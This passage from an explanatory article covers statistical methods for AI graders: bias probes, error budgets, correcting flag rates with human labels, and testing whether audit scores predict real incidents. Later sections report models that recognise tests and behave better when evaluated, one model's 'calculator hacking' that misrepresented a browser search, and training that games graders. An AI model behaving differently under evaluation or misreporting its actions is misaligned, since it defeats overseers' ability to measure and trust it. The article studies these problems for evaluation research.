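- The detection threshold is the smallest difference, in checklist elements, at which target sensitivity reaches 75%.
- The criterion is how readily the grader declares a tie.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
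|---|---|---|---|
| Dark current | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw false preference | 100% | 99% | 26% |
| Stable cross-sensitivity | 3% | 45% | 0% |
| Positional false preference | 97% | 53% | 8% |
| Detection threshold | 4 elements | 1 or less | 1 or less |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model almost never declared a tie between equal answers, but they need different remedies. If the developer counts a winner only when the model picks the same answer after their order is swapped, nearly all of Llama's false preferences disappear. The smaller Qwen model would still name a winner in 45% of the equal pairs, because it responds to the wording. Whether that is an error depends on what the grader is supposed to measure. Usami and colleagues treat style as irrelevant because their checklist does not count it, but style might deserve marks in an essay exam.

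The researchers then gave the larger Qwen model a stricter prompt, which told it to declare a tie whenever answers differed only in things like wording or length. Its false preferences fell from 26% to zero. But when one answer had a single extra element, the model picked it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. It never picked the worse answer, and it still got every pair right when the answers were five elements apart. The researchers conclude that prompting changes how large a difference the model requires before it states a preference, but doesn't change its ability to detect small differences.

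One model under two prompts is weak evidence for such a general claim, and all three models are small and date from 2024. The tradeoff between false alarms and misses is familiar, though, because any detector with an adjustable threshold has it. A developer who rewrites a prompt to stop false alarms should check what the grader now misses.

### Estimating several biases at once

Probes test one change at a time, on material that someone has to construct. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a statistical framework for estimating several biases from ordinary grading data. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe it as a regression in which each score depends on a sum of effects:

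tendency toward a high score = overall average + grader + model graded + grader-and-model pair + item + length

The grader effect is severity, as in the Rasch model. The pair effect captures favouritism, such as when a grader scores one company's model higher than expected from the grader's general leniency and the model's general quality. The analyst can drop or add terms, and compares the versions to see which fits the data best.

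The regression places each answer on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the nine cutpoints that divide that scale into scores from 1 to 10, so the steps between scores can be unequal. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Estimates for graders who gave few scores also draw on data from other graders of the same type, human or AI.

Dubois and colleagues use the framework to explain an example in which Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is below zero. Such a low value would normally suggest that the graders are useless, but the regression shows that the humans score higher than the AI graders on every item. Subtracting each grader's severity raises alpha substantially. A developer in that position should calibrate the grader. If alpha had stayed low, a clearer rubric would have been the better remedy.

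All the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in real graders. The regression also estimates only differences between graders. If two AI graders each favour their own company's model, it can detect the pattern, but only human scores or some other reference can show which grader is closer to the truth.

### An error budget

Once a developer knows what moves the readings, the next step is to work out how much each source contributes to the uncertainty of the final figure. Messing's method is to run a small pilot in which several grader models score the same items under several prompt wordings, with repeated calls, and then to split the variance. In simplified form, the variance of an average score is:

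items/N + wordings/V + graders/M + (items × graders)/(N × M) + calls/(N × V × M × R)

Each name stands for the variance from that source, and N, V, M and R are the numbers of items, wordings, grader models and repeated calls. The "items × graders" term is the variance from particular graders being unusually harsh or lenient on particular items. Messing's full version has more such terms.

An ordinary confidence interval is calculated only from the variation between scores and the number of items. Suppose a grader flags 20% of transcripts, and other reasonable choices of grader would give rates that vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 transcripts, the ordinary standard error is 4 points, and including the choice of grader raises it to 6.4. With 10,000 transcripts, the ordinary standard error falls to 0.4 points, but the full one falls only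 to 5.0. The developer would publish 20% give or take 0.8 points, when the margin including the choice of grader is nearly 10. More transcripts give a more precise estimate of the rate this grader would produce across all transcripts, but that rate may be far from another grader's.

Messing found this pattern in real data. One test used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three AI graders judging whether each response was safe. The sources contributed the following shares of the variance of the average:

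| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader model | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Particular graders on particular items | 16.7% |
| Particular graders with particular wordings | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording by itself | under 0.5% |
| Repeated calls | under 0.5% |

In this test and in one on political texts, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error on the safety test by 49% for nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% for 120 times the cost. These figures are specific to the graders and prompts in the pilot. On the multiple-choice test, which was scored with an answer key, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding more of them was the most cost-effective improvement.

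Messing also simulated studies with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. The target was the average verdict of three AI graders under five wordings, and a 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. With one grader and one wording, the ordinary interval did reasonably well for 100 matches, but for 2,000 matches it contained the target only 78% of the time. Because the target was itself an average of AI verdicts, this result shows how much one setup can differ from similar ones, but not how far any of them is from the truth.

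Repeated calls shrink only the last term of the formula. Some developers still publish intervals based on reruns alone, and Messing quotes OpenAI's own warning that its method can produce "overly tight" intervals. Averaging calls also does not reduce bias. Taking a majority vote makes the result more repeatable than a single call but can make errors more frequent. If a grader wrongly flags a certain honest transcript on 70% of calls, a single call is wrong 70% of the time, but the majority of five independent calls is wrong 84% of the time.

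Averaging over different grader models helps more, because some of their errors cancel. On Chatbot Arena, it raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders scored each answer separately, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the answers directly. Averaging can't remove an error that all the graders share.

Scoring with several AI graders and prompts leaves developers less room to pick a flattering result. Meta tested 27 private versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score. Messing estimates that, on the matches in the study, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would gain 56 rating points with one AI grader and one prompt, 45 with human voting, and 32 with three AI graders and five prompts.

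A developer with a locked grader doesn't need to average over other graders to report that "version 1.3 flags 8% of transcripts". But if the claim is that "8% of transcripts are deceptive", disagreement between graders suggests that version 1.3 may be off by several points. The developer can still use a single grader by comparing it with human labels and correcting the rate.

### Correcting a rate

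The correction needs two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of deceptive transcripts that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest transcripts that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from two sources, deceptive transcripts that the grader catches and honest ones that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

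observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of transcripts as deceptive. The estimated true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is 3.5%. Among 1,000 transcripts, about 35 are deceptive, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the 965 honest ones, which is 48. So 60% of the flags are false, although the grader correctly classifies at least 90% of both deceptive and honest transcripts. The correction fixes the rate but doesn't identify which flags are false, so someone still has to read a flagged transcript before acting on it.

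When deception is rare, small errors in the specificity change the estimated rate a lot. With the same 8% flag rate, a specificity of 0.93 would imply a true rate of 1.2%, and 0.97 would imply 5.7%. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 only moves the estimate from 3.5% to 4.0%. If the specificity were below 0.92, the estimate would be negative, because the grader should flag more than 8% of cases even with no deception. A negative estimate can arise by chance, but it can also mean that the grader behaves differently on the new material.

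Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes these uncertainties. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses this variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/h + t² × Se(1 − Se)/d] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n machine-graded transcripts, t is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, estimated from d deceptive and h honest transcripts with human labels. If n is 10,000, h is 200 and d is 25, the 95% interval for t runs from about zero to 7%, and 95% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Grading 100,000 transcripts instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval, so the developer needs more labelled honest transcripts.

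Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labelling effort, which for this grader means labelling about eight honest transcripts for every deceptive one. The labelled set doesn't need the same mix as the real material, because the formula uses the two error rates separately. The developer can therefore add suspicious or staged cases to get enough deceptive ones. But choosing them from transcripts the grader flagged would make its sensitivity look perfect, and staged deception may be easier to spot than real deception.

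### Adding a small human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, estimates the grader's bias directly from a random sample. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. The grader labels all 10,000 transcripts and flags 8.0%.
2. The developer draws 500 of them at random, and people label these without seeing the grader's labels. They find 19 deceptive transcripts, or 3.8%.
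3. The grader flagged 42 of the same 500, or 8.4%, made up of 17 deceptive transcripts and 25 honest ones. Its rate is therefore 4.6 points too high in this sample.
4. The developer subtracts this bias from the rate for the full set, which leaves 8.0% − 4.6%, or 3.4%.

The large sample is supposed to make the estimate more precise, and the small one removes the bias. But here the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the 500 human labels alone. The grader and the people disagreed on 27 transcripts, more than the 19 that people found deceptive, so the estimate of the bias is noisier than a simple count of the deceptive transcripts.

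A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader only as much weight as it deserves:

estimated rate = people's rate + weight × (grader's rate in the full set − grader's rate in the small sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's labels track the people's, and here it is about 0.38. The same 500 labels then give these results:

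| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.8% | 2.1% to 5.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.3% | 0.9% to 5.7% |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 3.4% | 1.3% to 5.5% |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.38 | 3.6% | 2.3% to 5.0% |

With the better weight, the 500 human labels are worth about 740. If deception were more common, at 30% of the transcripts, the same grader would make them worth more than 1,500. If the grader is useless, the best weight is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human labels, so in large samples it should do no worse than using those labels alone.

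The Rogan-Gladen correction can do worse than an estimate made from the same human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated that even in the best case, where half the items are positive and machine grading is free and unlimited, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to do better. They tested seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

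Rogan-Gladen stays correct when the proportion of deceptive transcripts differs between the labelled set and the new material, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer if the labelled set has proportionally more deceptive transcripts, unless the analyst reweights the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and favours the prediction-powered one on precision. For a single test run, a fresh random sample with PPI++ therefore seems the better choice. Rogan-Gladen is more attractive when a developer has to reuse old labels, but the developer must then assume that the grader's error rates haven't changed.

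### Comparing two models

Reusing labels is most tempting when a developer compares two models, since one labelled set costs half as much as two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can point to the wrong winner. If both models share one estimate of sensitivity and specificity, the specificity cancels when the analyst subtracts one corrected rate from the other:

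corrected gap = observed gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Since J is below 1 for any imperfect grader, the shared correction always enlarges the observed gap. This is right if the grader has the same error rates for both models. But suppose two assistants are each deceptive in 10% of transcripts, and the grader has a specificity of 0.95 for the first and 0.90 for the second, perhaps because the second's writing style triggers more false positives. The grader flags 13.5% of the first assistant's transcripts and 18% of the second's. Correcting both with the first assistant's error rates gives 10% and 15.3%, so the false gap grows from 4.5 to 5.3 points. Grading more transcripts would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not correct the error.

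Fiedler tested this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam whose answer key gives the true accuracy. Two AI graders judged answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate:

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
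| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Both graders put the weaker model ahead, and the shared correction made its false lead about two to three times as large. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it barely distinguished Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and with Mistral Large as the grader, its interval missed the true value. The grader from the Gemma family was no more lenient toward Gemma 3 here, so bias toward related models doesn't explain the result.

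Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out sharing labels, but sharing can also be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, the true gap was 0.3 points and the differences in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels put the gap within a point of zero.

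Lee and colleagues present the Rogan-Gladen correction as robust to differences between labelled and new data, while Fiedler shows it failing badly. The results are consistent because Lee and colleagues assume that the grader's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler looks at cases in which they probably don't. Fiedler's case seems more realistic for comparisons between models, because models differ in style and in the mistakes they make. One model's mistakes may be much harder for a grader to spot, so each model should have its own labelled sample. A developer who cannot label a sample for each model should not name a winner when the gap is small.

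### Reporting the result

Fiedler's checklist covers whether a figure is raw or corrected, how the labels were obtained, and which sources of chance the interval includes. Authors should also publish sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a grading checklist, because an overall figure can hide a line the grader nearly always gets wrong. It also advises against quoting a reliability coefficient as if it described the grader, since the coefficient depends partly on the items in the test. Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, recommends adding the results of bias probes, an estimate of how far different graders' errors coincide, and a record of every change to the procedure.

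For the deception example, a short report might read:

Grader version 1.3 flagged 8.0% of 10,000 transcripts from the June test run. People labelled a random 500 of the 10,000 without seeing the flags. Combining the flags and the human labels with PPI++ gives an estimated deception rate of 3.6% (95% interval 2.3% to 5.0%). The grader flagged 17 of the 19 transcripts that people called deceptive (sensitivity 0.89, interval 0.69 to 0.97) and 25 of the 481 that they called honest (specificity 0.95, interval 0.92 to 0.96). The interval for the rate covers chance in the selection of transcripts but not errors in the human labels.

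Every correction in this family pulls the result toward the human labels, including any bias in them. Chen and colleagues found that predictors that saw only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. This doesn't prove that the voters were careless, because guessing between two answers would get about half right, and good answers may also look better on the surface. But it does mean that a grader could come close to such labels, and a correction could make its average match them exactly, even if the grader and the voters were both responding partly to style.

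## Testing whether the reading predicts the outcome that matters

Correcting a grader's errors brings its results closer to the human labels, but decisions are seldom about the labels themselves. For example, a developer audits a model to reduce incidents after release. Medical statisticians have studied for decades how well a surrogate measure can stand in for the outcome that matters. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is one of the best-known warnings about relying on surrogates.

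### The CAST trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives.

CAST began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's copy of the trial registry. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Each first took a drug openly, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main trial. That trial randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which.

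In April 1989, the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died from them, compared with 16 on placebo.

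This result is hard to explain away because the open first stage had already shown that the drugs suppressed extra beats in every patient in the comparison. The drugs improved the surrogate but killed people through some other effect, which the investigators could not identify at the time. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes.

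More accurate heart monitors would not have prevented these deaths. Similarly, even if AIM-NASH matched a panel of pathologists on every slide, that would not prove a link between biopsy scores and liver failure.

### Prentice's criteria and the trial-level approach

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published criteria for a valid surrogate:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the outcome.
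- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received.

The last criterion, P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate), is the most demanding. It means that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate. The CAST drugs must have violated it, because if the risk of death had depended only on extra beats, and fewer beats had meant less risk, suppressing them could not have raised the number of deaths.

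Prentice's criteria concern patients within one trial, so meeting them says little about the next drug. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed an approach that compares whole trials. For each trial, the statistician estimates the drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, and then fits a line through the results:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + scatter

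The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in the drugs' effects on the outcome that the line explains. At 1, a new drug's effect on the surrogate would predict its effect on the outcome exactly, and at 0 it would predict nothing. The method needs many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and it assumes that the next drug resembles the earlier ones.

That assumption also limits how far negative findings about a surrogate or a drug apply. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

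### From drug trials to changes in an AI product

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the trial-level approach to AI products. Its running example is a company that rewrites the prompt of its customer-support agent, and each change to the agent corresponds to a drug trial. According to an AI grader, the new version resolves more test tickets correctly. The company could run an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen customers, and count the problems that stay resolved for a week without help from a human. That takes time, so the company would rather launch on the grader's result alone.

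Schultzberg separates four claims that people make when they call a grader valid:

| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The grader labels single outputs correctly | Agreement with human labels |
| Cross-system | The grader ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores compared with human preferences |
| Unit | For each user, a change affects the outcome only through the score | Score and outcome measured on the same users |
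| Trial | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome | Many past changes, with both effects measured |

Most validation of AI graders concerns outputs or rankings of systems, but the decision to launch depends on the trial-level claim.

Schultzberg proves that unit-level surrogacy, which is Prentice's condition, neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it. For example, a series of changes might each raise the score by one or two points, with higher-scoring replies making users happier in a random half of the changes and less happy in the other half. Within each change, happiness depends only on the score, so Prentice's condition holds. Yet each change has a 50% chance of doing harm, whatever its gain in score. Conversely, every change might move the average score and average happiness by the same amount, while chance affects each user's score and happiness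 separately. The gain in score then predicts the effect on happiness perfectly. But because each user's score is noisy, knowing which version the user saw helps predict that user's happiness even when the score is known, so Prentice's condition fails.

To measure trial-level surrogacy, the company needs records of past changes, and both effects in those records contain noise. The noise shrinks the observed relationship:

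observed R-squared = true R-squared × reliability of score effects × reliability of outcome effects

Reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, including noise. In the support example, the true score effects have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so the reliability of the measured score effects is 0.8. For the outcome effects, the true variance and the noise variance are both 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R-squared of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.24, and the company might discard a useful grader.

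Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known noise variances before calculating R-squared. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R-squared of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The correction assumes that errors in the two effects are unrelated, which may not hold if the company grades the same conversations it uses to measure the outcome. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, a true R-squared of 0.60 came out as 0.86.

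### A rule for shipping, testing or stopping

The fitted line turns a gain in score into a prediction:

predicted outcome effect = average outcome effect + slope × (observed gain in score − average gain in score)

The company picks a risk it can tolerate, such as 10%. It ships a change if the probability that the change has no effect or does harm is at most 10%, and stops the change if the probability of an improvement is at most 10%. It sends everything else to an A/B test. In the example, a change must gain at least 2.94 points on the grader's test to ship. At that gain, the predicted improvement in resolved problems is 0.28 points with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. The company stops changes that lower the grader's score by more than 3.02 points.

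Under this rule, the company ships 14% of changes, stops 6% and still has to test 80%, even though a trial-level R-squared of 0.6 is fairly high. At an R-squared of 0.3, the threshold rises to 4.84 points and fewer than 3% of changes ship. These figures assume that the company knows the true relationship and that the effects follow a normal distribution. In one simulation where a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship, the company shipped few changes under the rule, but 26% of those did not improve the outcome.

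A grader whose accuracy differs between the old and new versions creates a separate problem. Suppose the old version resolves 63% of test tickets and the new version resolves 65%. The grader has a specificity of 0.95 for both, but it marks 90% of the old version's correct replies as correct and only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new style is less familiar.

| | Tickets truly resolved | Correct replies passed | Incorrect replies passed | Total passed |
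|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63% | 56.70% | 1.85% | 58.55% |
| New version | 65% | 56.55% | 1.75% | 58.30% |

A true gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25. If the grader's sensitivity were the same for both versions, it would have shown a gain of 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign. If the company knows only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity might differ by up to three points between versions, the observed loss is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points. As in Fiedler's comparisons of models, the company can address this by having people label a sample from each version.

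### The headline experiment

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate randomised test. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

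The measurements were reliable (0.93 for the score effects and 0.74 for the click effects), but the grader's ratings barely predicted which headline would attract more clicks, with a corrected R-squared of 0.023. Under the rule, a headline needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship, so all 183 changes went to a test.

This demonstration is somewhat easy because clarity and clickability are different qualities in a headline, and Schultzberg knowingly chose the mismatch. It shows that a precise score can be useless for predicting an outcome, and that the rule prevents reliance on such a score. A grader that rated how tempting each headline was might have done much better.

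Mixing different kinds of changes can produce the opposite error. Suppose the score doesn't predict the outcome among prompt edits or among model replacements, but replacements tend to raise both the score and the outcome while edits tend to lower both. In Schultzberg's constructed example, the R-squared is 0 within each group and 0.81 when they are combined. The company has to define the kinds of changes before it looks at the results, and estimate the relationship separately for each.

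### Why the rule needs random audits

Once the company starts using the rule, it no longer measures outcomes for changes it ships or stops based on their scores alone. It still measures outcomes for changes with middling scores, which go to A/B tests. If high-scoring changes stop helping customers, the results of those tests can look almost the same as before.

Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per round. From the seventh round on, gains beyond two points on the true score reduced the outcome, as might happen if staff learned to please the grader. The simulated company kept shipping about 19 changes per round. About 31% of them left the outcome unchanged or made it worse, three times the promised maximum. A monitor that watched only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs.

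The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random share of the changes that would ship anyway under the rule. When 40% of them were audited, the monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. The tests don't have to delay a launch, since a small group of customers can keep the old version for comparison. But they use up part of the saving that made the grader attractive.

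### Calibrating a grader to trusted labels

Some outcomes, such as an expert's verdict on an answer, are costly but quick to obtain. For these, the developer can check the relationship directly. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose the following procedure for comparing versions of an AI system:

1. A cheap AI grader scores all the answers, and a trusted source labels a small share of those from one version.
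2. A fitted curve converts the grader's scores into predicted labels. It can take the length of an answer into account, in case the grader favours long ones.
3. For every other version, the trusted source labels a small sample. If the curve's average error there differs from zero, the developer refits it or does not publish a figure for that version.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, answered by five versions of an AI system, one of them deliberately unhelpful. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the procedure ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer. The curve fitted to one version also worked for three of the other four. For the unhelpful version, it predicted scores that were much too high, and the check detected this error.

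Two common shortcuts failed. The first was to put ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw scores. These contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The second was to estimate how a new version would perform by reweighting an old version's answers instead of generating new ones. Even after Landesberg and Narayan stabilised the weights, this method ranked pairs of versions correctly only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. It failed because the old version had rarely produced the kinds of answers the new one would give, and a standard diagnostic for the weights did not reveal the problem.

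The trusted source in this experiment was GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap grader can predict an expensive grader's verdicts, but not whether either predicts what users experience. The check also covers only averages, so overrating answers for one group of users could cancel out underrating them for another. Finally, it requires an outcome that can be traced to a particular answer. A developer can't wait for trusted labels if the outcome is an incident that occurs months later, after thousands of steps by an AI agent.

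### Training and selecting for the score

A score reflects the quality a developer cares about, other features that the grader rewards, and chance. Suppose quality accounts for half the variation in scores and is unrelated to the rest. Then a version that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better in quality, and one that scores 20 points above is 10 points better. The score still helps the developer pick a good version, but the more versions the developer chooses from, the more the winner's score tends to overstate its quality.

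Training a model on the score can do more damage, because it can change how the score relates to the outcome. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and features other than quality may be easier to change. Data from earlier models are then weak evidence about the trained model, because those models did not get high scores in the same way.

In alignment tests, one such feature is whether the model recognises the test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that some of the alignment training given to OpenAI's o3 at least doubled how often it reasoned about being evaluated. In a separate training run on another model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Hobbhahn also describes experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. A model's score can therefore improve partly because the model has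 become better at noticing tests.

Tests are easy for models to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In alignment tests, the tested model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of transcripts, compared with 0.12% in real use. More recently, GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than its predecessor. According to the news site Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this limits what its tests of the model can show.

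These measurements show one way scores can improve without better behaviour in use. They do not measure how much predictive value a given test has lost, which would require data on outcomes. There is also some evidence that training toward a test can improve behaviour in use. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. That is plausible, since the tests were based on actual misbehaviour, but the company gives no figures and added monitoring in the same period.

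Keeping some tests out of both training and selection is a sensible precaution. For its jailbreak tests of Astra, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Held-out tests like these limit overfitting to particular prompts, but they are less effective against a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

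### Do better audit scores mean fewer incidents?

To test whether an audit score predicts incidents in use, a developer would need to collect comparable changes to its models, such as rounds of safety training, and record how each one affected the score and the incident rate. The incident counts should not come from the audit's own grader, because its blind spots could lower both figures. Old and new versions should run side by side with randomly assigned users, since what people ask for changes over time. The collection also needs some changes that the audit rated as worse. No developer should release a model that looks dangerous to fill a gap in the data, but a developer could include changes that raised the score only slightly, or study worse-rated models in limited, closely monitored use inside the company.

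When incidents are rare, this test needs a very large sample. A developer would need about 3.5 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8 incidents per 100,000 conversations, at the usual 5% significance level. People can't read that many, so an AI grader has to do at least the first count.

The study by Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, comes closest to providing these data. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted misbehaviour in these replies, and the team used the rate as a forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic. They also compared their forecasts with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a traditional test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.

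For nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, the team checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change in real use:

| | Simulated deployment | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 changes | 20 correct | 16 correct |
| 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 correct | 7 correct |

A coin toss would get 13 or 14 of the 27 right, so the traditional test predicted direction only slightly better than chance. This slightly understates the test's accuracy, because no model produced any failures on the test for extremist content, and the team counted these three ties as wrong predictions. Without them, the challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly in 16 of 24 cases.

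The published rates also allow a rough estimate of trial-level surrogacy. The R-squared between the logarithms of the predicted and actual changes is about 0.3 for both methods. This excludes one case in which the test rate fell to zero and the three changes in extremist content, whose direction the simulation predicted correctly each time. With 23 comparisons from three releases, the true value could easily be much higher or lower, and noise in the rare counts pulls the estimate down. Still, 0.3 is far from the 0.91 correlation that the team reports between forecast and actual rates. That correlation mostly reflects how much more common some kinds of misbehaviour are than others, which a developer already knows from the previous model.

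The data did not support the team's registered hypothesis that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Simulation was closer for 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It did do better where rates had changed a lot. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering could reduce.

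All these outcomes are readings from an AI grader that was applied in the same way before and after release. If the grader misses a certain kind of deception, it misses it both times, so the forecast looks accurate. The study therefore tests whether readings on simulated conversations predict readings on real ones, not whether they predict harm. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will also probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so OpenAI still recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks.

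Outsiders can try a weaker version with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For each category of misbehaviour, they ranked five OpenAI models by their rates on WildChat and in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which is moderate evidence that the method detects differences between models. But forecasting errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to work by AI agents than for the others. This is a serious gap because developers increasingly worry about agents.

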